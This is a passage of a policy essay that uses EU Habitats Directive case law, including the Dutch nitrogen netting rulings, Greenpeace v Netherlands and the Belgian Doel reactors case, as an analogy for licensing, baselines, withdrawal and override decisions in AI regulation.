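The result then depended on the baseline, which came from the business's nature permit or, if it had none, from the environmental permission in force when Article 6 began to apply to the site. If the business had later accepted a stricter permission, that one counted. The baseline was therefore what a business was allowed to emit, which could be far more than it did emit. For example, a farmer who had permission for 300 cows but kept only 200 could build a pig shed that emitted as much as 100 cows without exceeding the baseline, although the emissions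 reaching the bog from the farm would rise by half.

### The rendering plant and the power station

Rendac processes carcasses and other animal remains at Son en Breugel, in North Brabant. In 2020 the province gave it a permit to convert a boiler, add a biogas engine and change the running hours of its other engines. The baseline was a 2017 permit granted under the nitrogen programme. That permit included a fat-burning engine and a combined heat and power plant that did not exist, so Rendac was offsetting real emissions partly against emissions that were not occurring.

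Environmental groups challenged the permit, and a district court annulled it. The same court had annulled a permit for the Amercentrale, a power station that had shut one of its two coal-fired units and was switching to biomass. It reasoned that the continuing duty to prevent deterioration limits how far an operator can offset a project's effects against unused permitted capacity.

On 18 December 2024 the Raad van State (2024) rejected that reasoning in the Rendac case, but changed its own case law in a way that affected many more businesses. It relied on two Court of Justice judgments, from 2018 and 2023, under which an authority screening a project may not count measures against harm unless they are standard features that every project of the same kind must have. The Raad van State concluded that an authority may not subtract the effects of the old situation at screening either.

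Screening now covers the whole operation as it will be after the change. In the court's example, a farm with three barns fits cleaner equipment in two and builds a fourth, and the authority must assess all four. A business avoids this only if it continues one and the same project, and the court expects that most changes will not qualify. Stibbe notes that even modernisation to meet new safety rules may turn an existing activity into a new project.

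Businesses may still use netting in the appropriate assessment, where it counts as a protective measure. But it must satisfy additionality, the rule from the nitrogen programme case that a reduction the site needs cannot also support a permit. The Raad van State applied this rule to the entire baseline, including the parts of a business that continue unchanged. The farmer with four barns therefore depends on the authority to explain why the site does not need a cut in nitrogen from the three old ones. The authority can do this by setting out what other measures it will take, when it will take them and when it expects them to work.

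The court left some of the old weaknesses in place. Authorities do not have to reassess an old permit before a business uses it as a baseline, even if the original assessment was inadequate, as it was for every permit under the nitrogen programme. Unused capacity in a nature permit still counts if the holder could lawfully bring it into use, but unbuilt parts of the older environmental permissions no longer do. The court acknowledged that netting with activities that stopped years ago can increase deposition, but left provinces to restrict this through their own policies, which they can do again now that businesses need permits.

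The new rules took effect immediately. Businesses that had relied on the old rules and started work between 2020 and the end of 2024 have until 1 January 2030 to comply. Until then, authorities may not penalise them for lacking a permit. According to Van Velzen-de Boer (2025), a ruling of May 2025 confirmed that additionality applies even if a project reduces deposition overall. Many authorities stopped granting permits, at least partly or for a time, because the national nitrogen policy was too weak to support the explanation they had to give.

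On 14 January 2026 the Raad van State extended the Rendac rules to land-use plans in a case from the town of Rijswijk. A council that amends a plan must now assess the entire amended plan. But the judges also made the additionality test easier for towns, as the minister told parliament in Ministerie van LVVN's *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (2026). A town has no power to take restoration measures for protected sites, so it only has to check public documents from the province or the state. The plan passes the test if these documents do not call for an end to what it already allowed. Rijswijk's plan passed, so the town can build its 1,000 homes.

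### Twenty thousand flights or half a million

Schiphol, the main Dutch airport, operated without a nature permit until September 2023. The agriculture minister then granted one for up to 500,000 take-offs and landings a year, relying on internal and external netting. On 4 June 2025 the district court in The Hague annulled the permit.

According to the government's answers in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg* (2025), the court found that the minister had correctly identified the airport's existing rights and, apart from a small item, correctly calculated the deposition. The permit failed on additionality. While the case was pending, the minister had argued that nitrogen deposition was in lasting decline, an argument that an earlier ruling had seemed to accept. After Rendac, that was no longer enough for sites at risk of deterioration. The minister had to show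 that deposition would fall as far as those sites needed, and within a foreseeable time.

In its appeal, the government mainly argues that additionality does not apply to an airport that continues what it was already allowed to do. State secretary for nature Rummenie (2025) adds in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over Wijziging van het Luchthavenverkeerbesluit Schiphol* that Schiphol has offset all its effects at 500,000 flights. On this view, the protected sites are no worse off with the permit than without it.

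*Nitrogen crisis* (2025), by the law firm De Brauw, makes the fuller legal argument. The firm points out that the Directive obliges the state to restore nature, while a business only has to avoid hindering that. The additionality requirement mixes these duties, so an applicant can lose a permit because the government has no plan. The firm also thinks the requirement has outlived its purpose, because the Court of Justice wanted to stop officials from counting the nitrogen programme's measures twice, and that programme no longer exists. It also warns that businesses will have no reason to invest in cleaner equipment if authorities take away part of what they save.

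Valentijn Wösten, an environmental lawyer, illustrates the choice by supposing that Schiphol grows from 480,000 to 500,000 flights. The old case law required an assessment of the extra 20,000, whereas Rendac requires one of all 500,000. According to Wösten (2026), in *27 oktober 10 uur, rechtszitting Raad van State*, the minister wants to assess only the 20,000. This is an opponent's account, but it fits the government's main ground of appeal. Wösten argues that past governments issued far too many permits, especially for livestock, and that nature cannot recover unless authorities can cut them back. Milieudefensie, one of the groups that challenged the permit, argued that the minister had set the baseline too high, but the district court did not accept this.

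The two sides are partly answering different questions. The government may well be right that the extra flights, once offset, add nothing. Wösten is asking whether the sites can bear the total, and 20,000 flights are only 4 percent of it. Judging the change alone would be reasonable if the state were dealing with the other 96 percent through another procedure. De Brauw is right that the Directive provides for this in the state's continuing duties, but the firm also reports that a court found the state in breach of those duties in January 2025. The firm's point about double counting is also weaker than it looks, because a province could still count a farm's closure toward its restoration plan while an airport used the same closure for netting.

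On 27 October 2026 the Raad van State held a hearing on whether to refer the matter to the Court of Justice. Its *Livestream zitting over verzoeken om prejudiciële vragen over Europese Habitatrichtlijn* (2026) lists the subjects: when an activity continues as one and the same project, how large the project is, how to assess its effects, and additionality. Alongside it, the judges heard a second case, described in the Raad van State's *Persagenda*, in which a dairy farmer in Eelde wants to close one of two farms and expand the other, using netting to offset the expansion.

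The court said it would rule later and does not seem to have announced a decision yet. If it refers questions to the EU Court of Justice, the Schiphol case could take months or years longer, according to *Raad van State overweegt gang naar Europees Hof in zaak natuurvergunning Schiphol* (2026), an article by SchipholWatch, which campaigns for a smaller airport. Rendac remains the law in the meantime, but the Court of Justice could overturn the part that matters most for existing activities.

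### A new version of an old model

Under the cockle ruling, a regulator would treat a new version of an AI model as a new project. The netting cases concern what the regulator should compare it with. Suppose a developer has a licence for one model and wants to replace it with another that can work unattended for days. Under a rule like Logtsebaan, the developer could release the new model without a licence if it showed that the model was no riskier than the old one. Under a rule like Rendac, the regulator would examine everything the new model can do, including what the old one could already do.

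The developer could claim credit for the old model at the next stage, but only if it withdrew that model before releasing the new one. A farmer likewise gets credit for an old barn by closing it or cutting its emissions. If the developer kept selling both models, there would be nothing to subtract. If it had published the old model's files, it could never claim the credit, because people would go on using their copies.

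Rendac's missing engine has a likely counterpart in AI too. A licence might allow a developer to give a model open access to the internet, while the developer actually offers the model only to a few hundred vetted users on a closed network. If regulators compared the next version with the licence, it could be far more dangerous than anything the public had used and still appear to add no risk. A legislature could prevent this by basing the comparison on actual use, which is stricter than the Dutch rule.

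The exception for standard features would carry over to AI fairly easily. If the law required every model to have a filter against requests about pathogens, the regulator could take that filter into account at screening, but it would have to leave a safeguard designed for one particular model to the full assessment.

### How developers and the EU Code use comparisons

In AI policy, marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds to what existing models already pose. Several developers include it in their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do before releasing a dangerous model. They revise these frameworks often, so the dates of the clauses below matter.

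Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 based its threshold on whether a model would uniquely enable somebody to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model that only did what other tools could already do would not meet it, however dangerous those tools were.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the ground that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, Anthropic said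 it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

These two clauses are more lenient than the rule the Dutch court abandoned. Logtsebaan let a farmer subtract the emissions that a new project would replace on the same site. A farmer could subtract a neighbour's emissions only by making sure that the neighbour stopped producing them. Under the developers' clauses, a competitor's system counts in favour of the next one even though it stays on the market.

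The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, sets firmer conditions. A developer can avoid an outside evaluation of a particular risk if its new model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The new model may score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it riskier. The reference model must have been through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. In either case, there must be no good reason to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

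This is a better baseline than a competitor's latest release, because somebody has usually judged the reference model as a whole. The allowance for older models is weaker. It accepts them as a baseline largely because they already existed, much like Dutch environmental permissions granted before a site was protected.

### Ten small steps

Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 5 percent to the risk of the model before it, and each new release adds exactly 5 percent. If the original model's risk is set at 100, the risk after *n* releases is 100 × 1.05ⁿ, or about 163 after ten releases.

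| Release | Risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

Every release passes, but the risk rises by 63 percent, and by the fifteenth release it has more than doubled. Better testing does not help, because the regulator in this example already measures each increase perfectly and still approves it.

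The result assumes that each model replaces the last, or that an attacker who has the newest model gains nothing from the others. If all eleven models stayed in use and their risks added up, the total risk would be about 14 times the original. The true figure is probably between these two, because the help models give attackers overlaps a good deal.

Now suppose that five companies make two releases each, and each compares its new model with the riskiest one on the market. The risk still rises by 63 percent, but each company has made only two small increases and can truthfully say that its competitors had already brought the risk almost to the current level.

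Here too, a fixed baseline would stop the drift. If the regulator allowed no model to exceed the original by more than 10 percent, the second release would narrowly fail, at 10.25 percent above the original. But a fixed baseline only keeps things from getting worse. If the original model was already too dangerous, every later model could match it and pass, just as an airport could keep depositing nitrogen on an overloaded heath indefinitely. Rendac therefore requires an assessment of the whole operation as well as a comparison with the baseline.

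### When a comparison is enough

A strong argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that refusing one that adds no risk protects nobody. Suppose one developer has published the files of a model that explains how to carry out a certain attack, and a second wants to sell access to a model that can explain the same thing, with a filter in front of it. An attacker can download the first model whatever the regulator decides about the second. Refusing the second would deny honest customers a useful product without making potential victims any safer.

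The argument works here because no one can withdraw the first model. If its developer only sold access to it, a regulator could withdraw both models, and treating the first as fixed would be a choice to leave it in use. The Dutch minister's case has this weakness, since the state has the power to reduce flights.

Whether to judge the change or the whole also depends on the kind of harm. A second source of instructions for an attack adds little to the first, but accidents grow with use. If a new model deletes customers' data at the same low rate per task as the old one, but people give it ten times as many tasks, it will delete ten times as much. Comparing failure rates would show no marginal risk. Harms like this add up, much as nitrogen does, so the regulator needs to look at the total.

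The comparison must also cover everything that affects an attacker's chances. A model with no more knowledge than its predecessor may still be cheaper, faster or easier for a novice to use. If two models are equivalent in all these respects and the older one cannot be recalled, a marginal test seems sufficient for that harm. Most frontier releases would not meet these conditions, because developers release new models mainly to offer capabilities the old ones lacked.

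Judging the whole can block improvements. Since the ruling of May 2025, a Dutch farm can be refused permission for a change that would reduce its deposition, and the heath goes on receiving the old amount. Similarly, an AI developer might keep a worse model on sale rather than submit a better one to a full assessment. A regulator could avoid this by provisionally licensing a clearly safer replacement, provided that the developer withdraws the old model. The regulator would then complete the full assessment by a fixed date. The five-year transition after Rendac did something similar for businesses that had already started.

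De Brauw's complaint would also apply to AI, since no single company can answer for the combined risk of all models. Based on the Rijswijk ruling, the work could be divided so that the regulator publishes a plan stating how far the total risk from existing models must fall and which of them it intends to restrict or withdraw. A developer would have to prove that its own model was safe, but for the total risk it would only need to check that the plan did not already require the withdrawal it was claiming as an offset. Without such a plan, developers would be stuck, as Dutch farmers are now, for reasons that had little to do with their own models.

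## Greenpeace v Netherlands and permissions already granted

A regulator could apply the netting rules perfectly and still leave a protected site in decline, because Article 6(3) applies only when somebody asks for permission. If a heath already receives too much nitrogen from permitted farms, roads and factories, refusing every new application does not reduce that nitrogen.

In 2020 a Dutch government advisory committee put the median critical load of nitrogen-sensitive nature at about 1,100 mol per hectare per year and the median deposition at about 1,600, so deposition had to fall by about 500 mol. Between 2019 and 2022 it fell by 5 to 7 mol in total. At that pace the reduction would take more than two centuries. In July 2023 Greenpeace sued the state for doing too little.

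### A duty to achieve a result

Greenpeace relied mainly on Article 6(2), the continuing duty to prevent deterioration, which Dutch law repeats. On 22 January 2025, the district court in The Hague held that the state had breached this duty (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2025). The government may choose its measures, but it has no discretion over their timing or scale. It must act without delay, before the damage occurs, and do enough to prevent it. The baseline for judging deterioration is the year a site's protection began, which for Dutch sites is 1994, 2000 or 2004.

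Greenpeace only had to show that the state's conduct probably caused deterioration or risked causing it. The state then had to remove every reasonable doubt, much as an authority must before it approves a new project. Verfassungsblog's *The Habitats Directive as a Tool for Systemic Biodiversity Litigation* (2025) describes this as a strength of the Directive, because claimants in climate cases often struggle to prove causation. The best evidence came from the Ecological Authority, an independent body that had reviewed official analyses of 70 sites. At most of these sites, deterioration had occurred, might occur or could not be ruled out. Nitrogen was a problem at 96 percent of the sites.

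The state replied that most of the nitrogen had fallen before protection began. The court thought that much of this older nitrogen had probably washed out of the soil or been removed with harvested plants and cut sods, and that the state had not shown that the older nitrogen alone explained the damage. The state also pointed to neighbouring countries, the source of 34 percent of the deposition. But the Netherlands exports four times as much nitrogen as it imports, which gives its neighbours little reason to help. The court accepted that drought and poor water quality also harm the sites, but it still held the state liable because the most vulnerable habitats cannot recover without a cut in nitrogen.

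### The urgent list and the order

Since 2021 the law had required the state to bring a growing share of nitrogen-sensitive nature below its critical load: 40 percent by 2025, 50 percent by 2030 and 74 percent by 2035. Because the targets are measured in hectares, the cheapest way to meet them is to start with land that is only slightly overloaded and leave the most overloaded habitats until last.

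Ecologists at the research centre B-WARE, working partly for Greenpeace and partly for a government task force, had drawn up an Urgent List of habitats where nitrogen deposition most urgently needed to fall. The "red" part covers 16 habitat types and three species' living areas that needed to be below their critical loads by the end of 2025. The "orange" part covers 15 types and two living areas, with a deadline of 2030. Together they make up 69 percent of nitrogen-sensitive nature, mainly heath, raised bog and drifting sand.

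Greenpeace wanted the court to enforce the list's deadlines or, failing that, to order 74 percent by 2030, but the judges refused. According to RIVM, 4 percent of the red area would have remained overloaded in 2025 even if every Dutch source had disappeared. A less demanding variant, 75 percent of the red area, might be achievable in time, but the judges could not tell how it would affect housing, energy and farming. They also saw no agreed scientific basis for setting a stricter figure than parliament had, since Greenpeace had not shown that the habitats were close to a point of no return. The judges said they might have had to make an exception if Greenpeace had shown this.

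The court held the state to its own law, which it interpreted as giving priority to the worst habitats. About 28 percent of the sensitive area was already below its critical load, so 22 percentage points remained to reach 50 percent. The court ordered the state to make up the whole difference on the Urgent List by 31 December 2030. Because the list covers 69 percent of the sensitive area, this amounts to 32 percent of the listed area. The state may still begin with the least overloaded habitats on the list.

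If the state misses the deadline, it must pay Greenpeace 10 million euros once, instead of the 100,000 euros a day Greenpeace had requested. Kemp (2025), in *Breaking ESG Litigation Update*, notes that Dutch courts seldom threaten the state with a penalty and refused to do so in the Urgenda climate case. Here the judges justified the penalty by citing the unlawful nitrogen programme and the new government's decision to scrap its predecessor's rural programme and fund. The sum is about 0.04 percent of the 24.3 billion euros planned for that fund, so it is unlikely to influence a government's decisions.

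### The appeal

The Ministerie van LVVN told parliament in April 2025 that the state would appeal, but the order applies in the meantime. The state now argues that it cannot meet the 2030 target, according to Greenpeace Nederland's *De Natuurzaak in hoger beroep* (2026). The state partly blames a 2023 scientific review that lowered many critical loads. The district court had already rejected this argument, because such reviews take place about every ten years and state-funded research in 2021 had pointed to lower values.

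The parties also disagree about how to calculate what is feasible. RIVM's *Theoretische scenario’s ten behoeve van hoger beroep Greenpeace* (2025) examines the ministry's scenarios for complying with the judgment. Greenpeace objects that the scenarios make the task look harder than it is, for instance by targeting only the largest emitters. It cites a study by the consultancy Gispoint in which farms meet the court's order by cutting their emissions 18 percent beyond existing policy, provided that many of the cuts are close to vulnerable sites. Greenpeace has also appealed, again asking for 74 percent by 2030 and for a penalty every year. The hearing is expected in March 2027.

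### What the Dutch regime has achieved

Dutch ammonia emissions fell by 65 percent between 1990 and 2021, and nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 57 percent. But most of the drop in nitrogen deposition came early. The B-WARE ecologists found almost no decline in the fifteen years before their 2024 report, and about three-quarters of the sensitive area was still above its critical load.

The official forecast in February 2024 was that the overloaded share would fall only from 72 percent in 2021 to 69 percent in 2030, or to 70 percent without the government's nitrogen measures. But this share is a crude indicator, because a hectare with a critical load of 1,100 mol counts as overloaded whether it receives 1,600 mol or 1,150. In the same forecast, the average excess shrinks by a third. According to Greenpeace, an official evaluation from 2026 projects a significant fall in deposition by 2030, mostly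 for reasons other than nitrogen policy, such as developments abroad and the end of a Dutch exemption from EU manure limits.

The regime's economic cost is harder to establish. There seems to be no official figure for the total and no official count of permits delayed or refused, and presumably many builders who expect a refusal never apply. The figures usually cited, such as 18,000 stalled construction projects, are rough or partial. Public budgets show only what governments were prepared to spend on a solution, which fell from 24.3 billion euros in the scrapped fund to a one-time 5 billion, plus 500 million a year for conservation work by farmers.

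### What the test caused and what late policy caused

The government's own lawyers attribute the stalled projects to overloaded habitats and limits on netting, though many people blame the no-adverse-effect test. The Landsadvocaat's *WUR-rapport "De Nederlandse stikstofcrisis. Van verwarring naar verbinding"* (2026), their June 2026 advice on a plan by researchers at Wageningen University, explains that applicants often need netting because so many habitats are overloaded. Since the Rendac ruling, an authority cannot accept netting without showing how the site will get the reduction it needs anyway.

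On this account, late emission policy caused most of the damage. If deposition had been below the critical loads, many of the same houses and barns would have passed the same test. The government was warned in 2012, when an independent commission on environmental assessment objected that the nitrogen programme granted room for new deposition based on expected recovery, when recovery needed to be guaranteed. The responsible state secretary answered that monitoring and later adjustments would provide enough certainty. Deposition hardly fell while the programme ran, and in 2018 it rose.

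The test did make new applicants bear the delay. A builder whose excavator would add a few grams of nitrogen had to wait, while established farms kept emitting much more under their permits. Some of that burden comes from how Dutch courts and officials apply the test, since Germany's threshold for counting nitrogen is much higher and the Dutch Rendac ruling can block even a cleaner barn. A weaker test would have spared many applicants the delay, but it would not have helped the heath.

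### The plan of June 2026

In June 2026 the agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, presented a plan to end the deadlock. Nieuws.nl's *Landsadvocaat* (2026) reports that the plan includes emission targets for each farm and zones with fewer livestock around nature areas. The provinces must also show for each site that emission cuts and restoration are together enough to allow new permits. Gemeente.nu's *Na jaren stilstand* (2026) adds that 500 million euros is available for priority areas.

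The state advocate advised in September that the plan offered "prospects" for permits, one area at a time. Nature would undoubtedly benefit, the advice said, but how much would depend on the details and on ecologists' assessments. Gemeente.nu describes the advice more strongly, as finding that the package meets the courts' requirements. The cautious version fits better with the June advice on the Wageningen plan, which would give each region an emission ceiling and divide it among farms. The lawyers supported that approach in principle but wanted an ecological justification for every site as well as a calculation. They also agreed that a farmer who only cuts emissions, by using a cleaner barn without adding animals, might not need a permit if the change demonstrably served the site's objectives, which would remove one of the worst effects of Rendac.

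PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, thinks the plan could achieve the government's emission target for 2035. But it warns that carrying it out "borders on" what is possible in ten years, and that more than half of the vulnerable areas would remain above their critical loads. If that share refers to hectares, the plan would fall short of the 50 percent the court ordered for 2030, and far short of the 74 percent the law requires for 2035. *Stikstofaanpak maakt hoger beroep tegen Greenpeace niet sterker* (Nieuwe Oogst, 2026) reports Greenpeace's claim that the plan will not help the state's appeal. Greenpeace has an obvious interest in saying so, but PBL's figures support the claim. The state advocate's optimism depends on measures that officials have yet to work out, a weakness similar to that of the nitrogen programme.

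Another criticism concerns existing permits. The Ecological Authority advised that authorities can change or withdraw a permit, and must do so if needed to prevent deterioration. Governments have mostly preferred to pay farmers to stop or move. Wösten, who opposes the minister, says the minister denies in the Schiphol appeal that authorities must be able to intervene in permits already granted, although the Raad van State has said since 2019 that they can and sometimes must. Wösten also notes that North Brabant intends to withdraw permits from a few livestock farms.

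### A continuing duty for AI

An approval test for AI would have the same gap. Suppose the models already in use had made it much easier to break into hospital networks. A regulator that refused every new model would keep the problem from getting worse but leave the hospitals as exposed as they were. A law based on Article 6 would therefore also need a continuing duty to keep the protected barriers from deteriorating, regardless of who caused the problem or whether the regulator had properly approved the models.

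The Greenpeace case suggests that such a duty needs a numerical target in the statute. The judges enforced a percentage that parliament had written into law but declined to choose a stricter one themselves. Without a statutory target, an AI regulator could claim for years that it was making progress. The target should also measure the barrier, for example by the share of hospital networks that testers can break into. If the target were instead a number of dangerous models to restrict, officials could meet it with models that hardly anyone used and leave the most popular one until last, just as the Dutch targets favoured the easiest hectares.

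To fulfil the duty, the regulator would need powers over models it had already licensed. It could limit who uses a model, cut off the model's internet access, order the developer to update it, or withdraw it. All of this is technically possible when the developer hosts the model on computers it controls and customers reach it over the internet. A new filter then applies to every customer at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model excessively flattering.

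These powers hardly work once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. A regulator could still order websites to remove the files and large computing companies not to run them, but this would inconvenience ordinary users more than determined attackers.

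For released weights, nearly all the protection therefore has to come before release, and a regulator has good reason to demand stronger evidence than it would for a hosted model. A farm is easier to deal with because closing it at least stops new emissions.

The nitrogen that has already fallen on the heath is a closer parallel. Verfassungsblog reads the judgment as requiring the state to keep even old deposition from causing new damage, for instance by removing nitrogen from the soil. The court did not go that far; it mainly found the state's figures on old deposition unconvincing. But the rule is sensible for AI. If nobody can withdraw a model that helps attackers, the state should strengthen what they attack, by repairing hospital software or screening DNA orders.

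### The growing cost of withdrawal

Hosted models can also become hard to withdraw for economic reasons. Suppose 2,000 businesses use a model in its first month, and each would need 10,000 euros to switch to another. Withdrawing the model would cost them 20 million euros. If 200,000 businesses use it two years later, the cost is 2 billion euros, although the model is no safer. A regulator that weighed costs against risks could have a good case for withdrawal in the first month and none two years later. People become attached to models too. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

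Under a duty like Article 6(2), the regulator could consider these costs when choosing measures but could not use them to excuse continuing deterioration. That limit may have little effect in practice. In the Netherlands, farmers had borrowed and built relying on their permits, and successive governments put off the reductions until a court intervened.

An AI law could limit this problem from the start. Licences could set an expiry date and also allow the regulator to restrict a model without compensation, so that customers would consider that risk before relying on the model. The law could require hospitals and other essential services to keep a tested alternative ready. The regulator could also act in stages, first barring new customers, then disabling the dangerous functions, and withdrawing the model only if that was not enough. Barring new customers is the least disruptive step and the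 one most worth taking early, because withdrawal would become harder if more customers came to depend on the model while the regulator investigated.

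## The Doel reactors and approval despite harm

A country can come to depend on something that damages a protected site. Article 6(4) sets out when the state may approve it despite the harm, and the Court of Justice examined those conditions in a case about two Belgian nuclear reactors.

Doel 1 and Doel 2 are on the river Scheldt near Antwerp, beside several protected sites. A 2003 law limited Belgian reactors to forty years of operation, so both were due to close in 2015, and Doel 1 stopped that February. In June parliament changed the law to give each reactor about ten more years, to secure the electricity supply. The extension required 700 million euros of modernisation work. The two reactors produced about 8 percent of the country's electricity, going by the output figures in *Extension of Doel 1 and Doel 2 is illegitimate* (2020), a note by the law firm Altius. Parliament voted without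 first having the environmental effects assessed, and two environmental associations asked the Constitutional Court to annul the 2015 law.

### What the Court required

The Constitutional Court put its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered in July 2019 and summarised its judgment in a press release, *The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations* (2019). The Court held that the law and the building work formed a single project, which needed an appropriate assessment before parliament adopted the law. Belgium could use the override only if that assessment was negative, and the Court gave no guidance on what compensation Belgium would then have to provide.

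The Court then set two levels of public interest. For an ordinary site, the need to secure the electricity supply at all times is enough. If the project might affect a site with a priority habitat or species, the state can rely on public safety only to prevent a "genuine and serious threat" of an interruption. Advocate General Kokott had similarly distinguished a minimum supply from enough power to meet all demand, and thought that a state could reasonably be told to import electricity if it only wanted to meet all demand. So a state with a weaker interest has to accept more alternatives. Neither Kokott nor the Court explained how to recognise a genuine and serious threat.

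The Court also allowed national judges to keep an unlawful law in force, but only if annulling it would seriously threaten the electricity supply and nothing else, including imports, could prevent this. The law may stay in force only for as long as it takes to remedy the breach. The state may carry out the missing assessment late, provided that it does not do so to get around the rules and that the assessment covers the effects since the project began.

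In March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the law but kept its effects until the end of 2022 at the latest. Altius reports that the judges considered Belgium's reserve capacity, its scheme for paying power stations to stay available, and its cables to other countries, and found them insufficient. The late assessment, SCK CEN's *Résumé non technique de l'Évaluation de l'impact environnemental* (2021), came out almost six years after parliament had voted. Doel 1 closed on 14 February 2025, one day before the date in the annulled law, according to Electrabel's *Final shutdown of Doel 1* (2025). World Nuclear News' *Fifth Belgian reactor is permanently shut down* reports that Doel 2 has closed too. The reactors ran for practically all of their extra ten years even though the associations had won their case.

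### How often governments use the override

Governments seem to use the override rarely. Each time they use it, they must tell the Commission what compensation they have adopted, but they need its opinion only for some projects that affect priority habitats or species. *Compensating Biodiversity Loss* (McGillivray, 2012) counts 21 notified projects and three published opinions from 2007 to 2010, or about five projects a year for the whole EU. The Commission had issued 15 opinions by July 2011 and, according to *Compensatory Measures in European Nature Conservation Law* (Van Hoorick, 2014), 20 by March 2014. There seems to be no newer count.

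These low numbers may have causes other than a strict override. Möckel's *Natura 2000 appropriate assessment and derogation procedure* (2017) cites a study which found that authorities in many member states judged most projects compatible with the sites, and that poor assessments were a persistent problem. A project that passes a poor assessment never needs the override. Quarrying firms have also traditionally "steered clear" of the procedure, according to Aggregates Business' *Developments dependent on Habitats Directive* (2013).

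The Commission has been lenient with the projects that do reach it. Only one of its first 15 opinions was negative, on a German industrial estate that had alternatives. The Commission had never rejected a project because the compensation was too weak, and it approved three projects before their compensation plans were final. McGillivray adds that the Commission relies on the government's account of the facts and had visited only one site. Ludwig Krämer, an environmental lawyer whom McGillivray quotes, doubted that any of the favourable opinions would survive review by the Court, and reported political intervention "at the highest national political level" in six cases.

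Van Hoorick's account is somewhat more favourable. The Commission did check that the new habitat matched the habitat that would be lost, and some later opinions required the compensation to be complete before the damage began. Compensation can also be expensive. For a reservoir at La Breña, Spain proposed measures costing more than 28 million euros, mainly expropriating 15 estates to provide habitat and food for the Iberian lynx.

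Developers complain that the override is too hard to use, and the small experimental projects that worry Natsouli support that complaint. Conservationists may also be right that it is granted too readily, given the Commission's record. The evidence of leniency is old and covers few cases, but it suggests that political support matters a good deal.

### Laws that presume a public interest

Recent EU laws have made it much easier to meet one of the conditions, that a project serve an overriding public interest. An emergency regulation passed during the energy crisis in December 2022 presumed that renewable energy projects did so. According to Københavns Universitet's *Bydende nødvendige hensyn til væsentlige samfundsinteresser* (2023), the regulation was to last 18 months and still required authorities to weigh each case, but the override was expected to become more common. The revised Renewable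 Energy Directive of 2023 extends the presumption until the EU reaches climate neutrality. Under the more cautious Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, strategic mining projects may count as serving an overriding public interest if they meet all the Habitats Directive's conditions.

The renewables law also presumes that these projects serve public health and safety, which are among the few grounds for approving a project where priority habitats are at stake. Belgium had to show a genuine and serious threat to its electricity supply to use that ground, whereas a wind farm is presumed to qualify. The developer must still show that there is no alternative, and the state must still compensate for the harm.

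More changes may follow. In September 2026 the member states agreed to seek faster environmental assessments, with an exhaustive list of "strategic projects", according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026). In the text it adopted in November, Parliament also asked the Commission to propose revising both nature directives after a review, Votemap.eu reports. BirdLife Österreich's *EU-Kommission stellt Naturschutz infrage* (2026) objects that the Commission's own stress test has so far found fault mainly with how states apply the directives rather than with their wording.

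A legislature could presume an overriding interest in AI for medicine or defence in the same way. But unlike a wind farm, a general-purpose model has many uses, and nearly every developer could claim the presumption because its model can help with medicine or defence. The presumption would have to cover a particular use, such as vaccine research at licensed laboratories, rather than the whole model.

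### Four reasons to release a model that failed

Under an AI version of the override, a government could not skip the tests by declaring an emergency, just as Belgium could not skip the assessment. A developer would have to rule out alternatives, which could include restricted access, delayed release, a less capable model or no release at all.

National security is the most obvious reason to approve a model despite harm. A defence ministry might want a model because it is good at breaking into networks, the same ability that made it fail the test. But the ministry can run the model on its own closed computers, so its need justifies a licence only for the ministry. Checking whether the ministry needs the model at all is harder, because much of the evidence will be secret. The Belgian law was annulled partly because members of parliament had voted without enough information about the extension's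 effects and the alternatives. For AI, judges or officials with security clearance would need to see the ministry's evidence, including what it had tried to do with older models.

Governments may also argue that a rival state will get ahead if they refuse a model. This argument needs more detail than it usually gets about which rival would get ahead, in which ability, by when, and what it could then do. Even a convincing answer may not justify public release, since a country can train a model and use it for research or defence without selling it to everyone. Publishing the model's files would also give it to the rival. A developer could correctly reply that sales pay for the next model, but the state could buy the model or fund the research instead. It could also negotiate limits with the rival. In Doel's terms, staying ahead in general is closer to wanting ample electricity than to preventing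 a blackout. If it were enough, every country could justify every release by pointing to the others.

The argument from medical benefit has better support, because the Directive itself names human health as a ground for approval despite harm. Its strength depends on how much of the benefit requires general release. Suppose a model would speed up vaccine research enough to save 1,000 lives a month, and 300 research institutes would account for 950 of them. If the regulator licensed only those institutes, opening the model to everyone would save another 50 lives a month. The developer may weigh only those 50 against the added danger of general release, because the safer alternative already saves the other 950. (Drug regulators weigh benefits too, but mostly for the patients who take the drug, while here strangers would bear much of the risk.) The developer could fairly object that nobody can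 predict which doctor or student will find the most valuable use. Restricting access does sacrifice some of that benefit, but the developer would have to offer some evidence of how much.

The regulator can estimate the harm from a delay in the same way. If the developer needs two months to finish a safeguard and the institutes already have access, waiting would lead to about 100 additional deaths on these figures. The regulator would have to compare those deaths with the harm the safeguard is likely to prevent.

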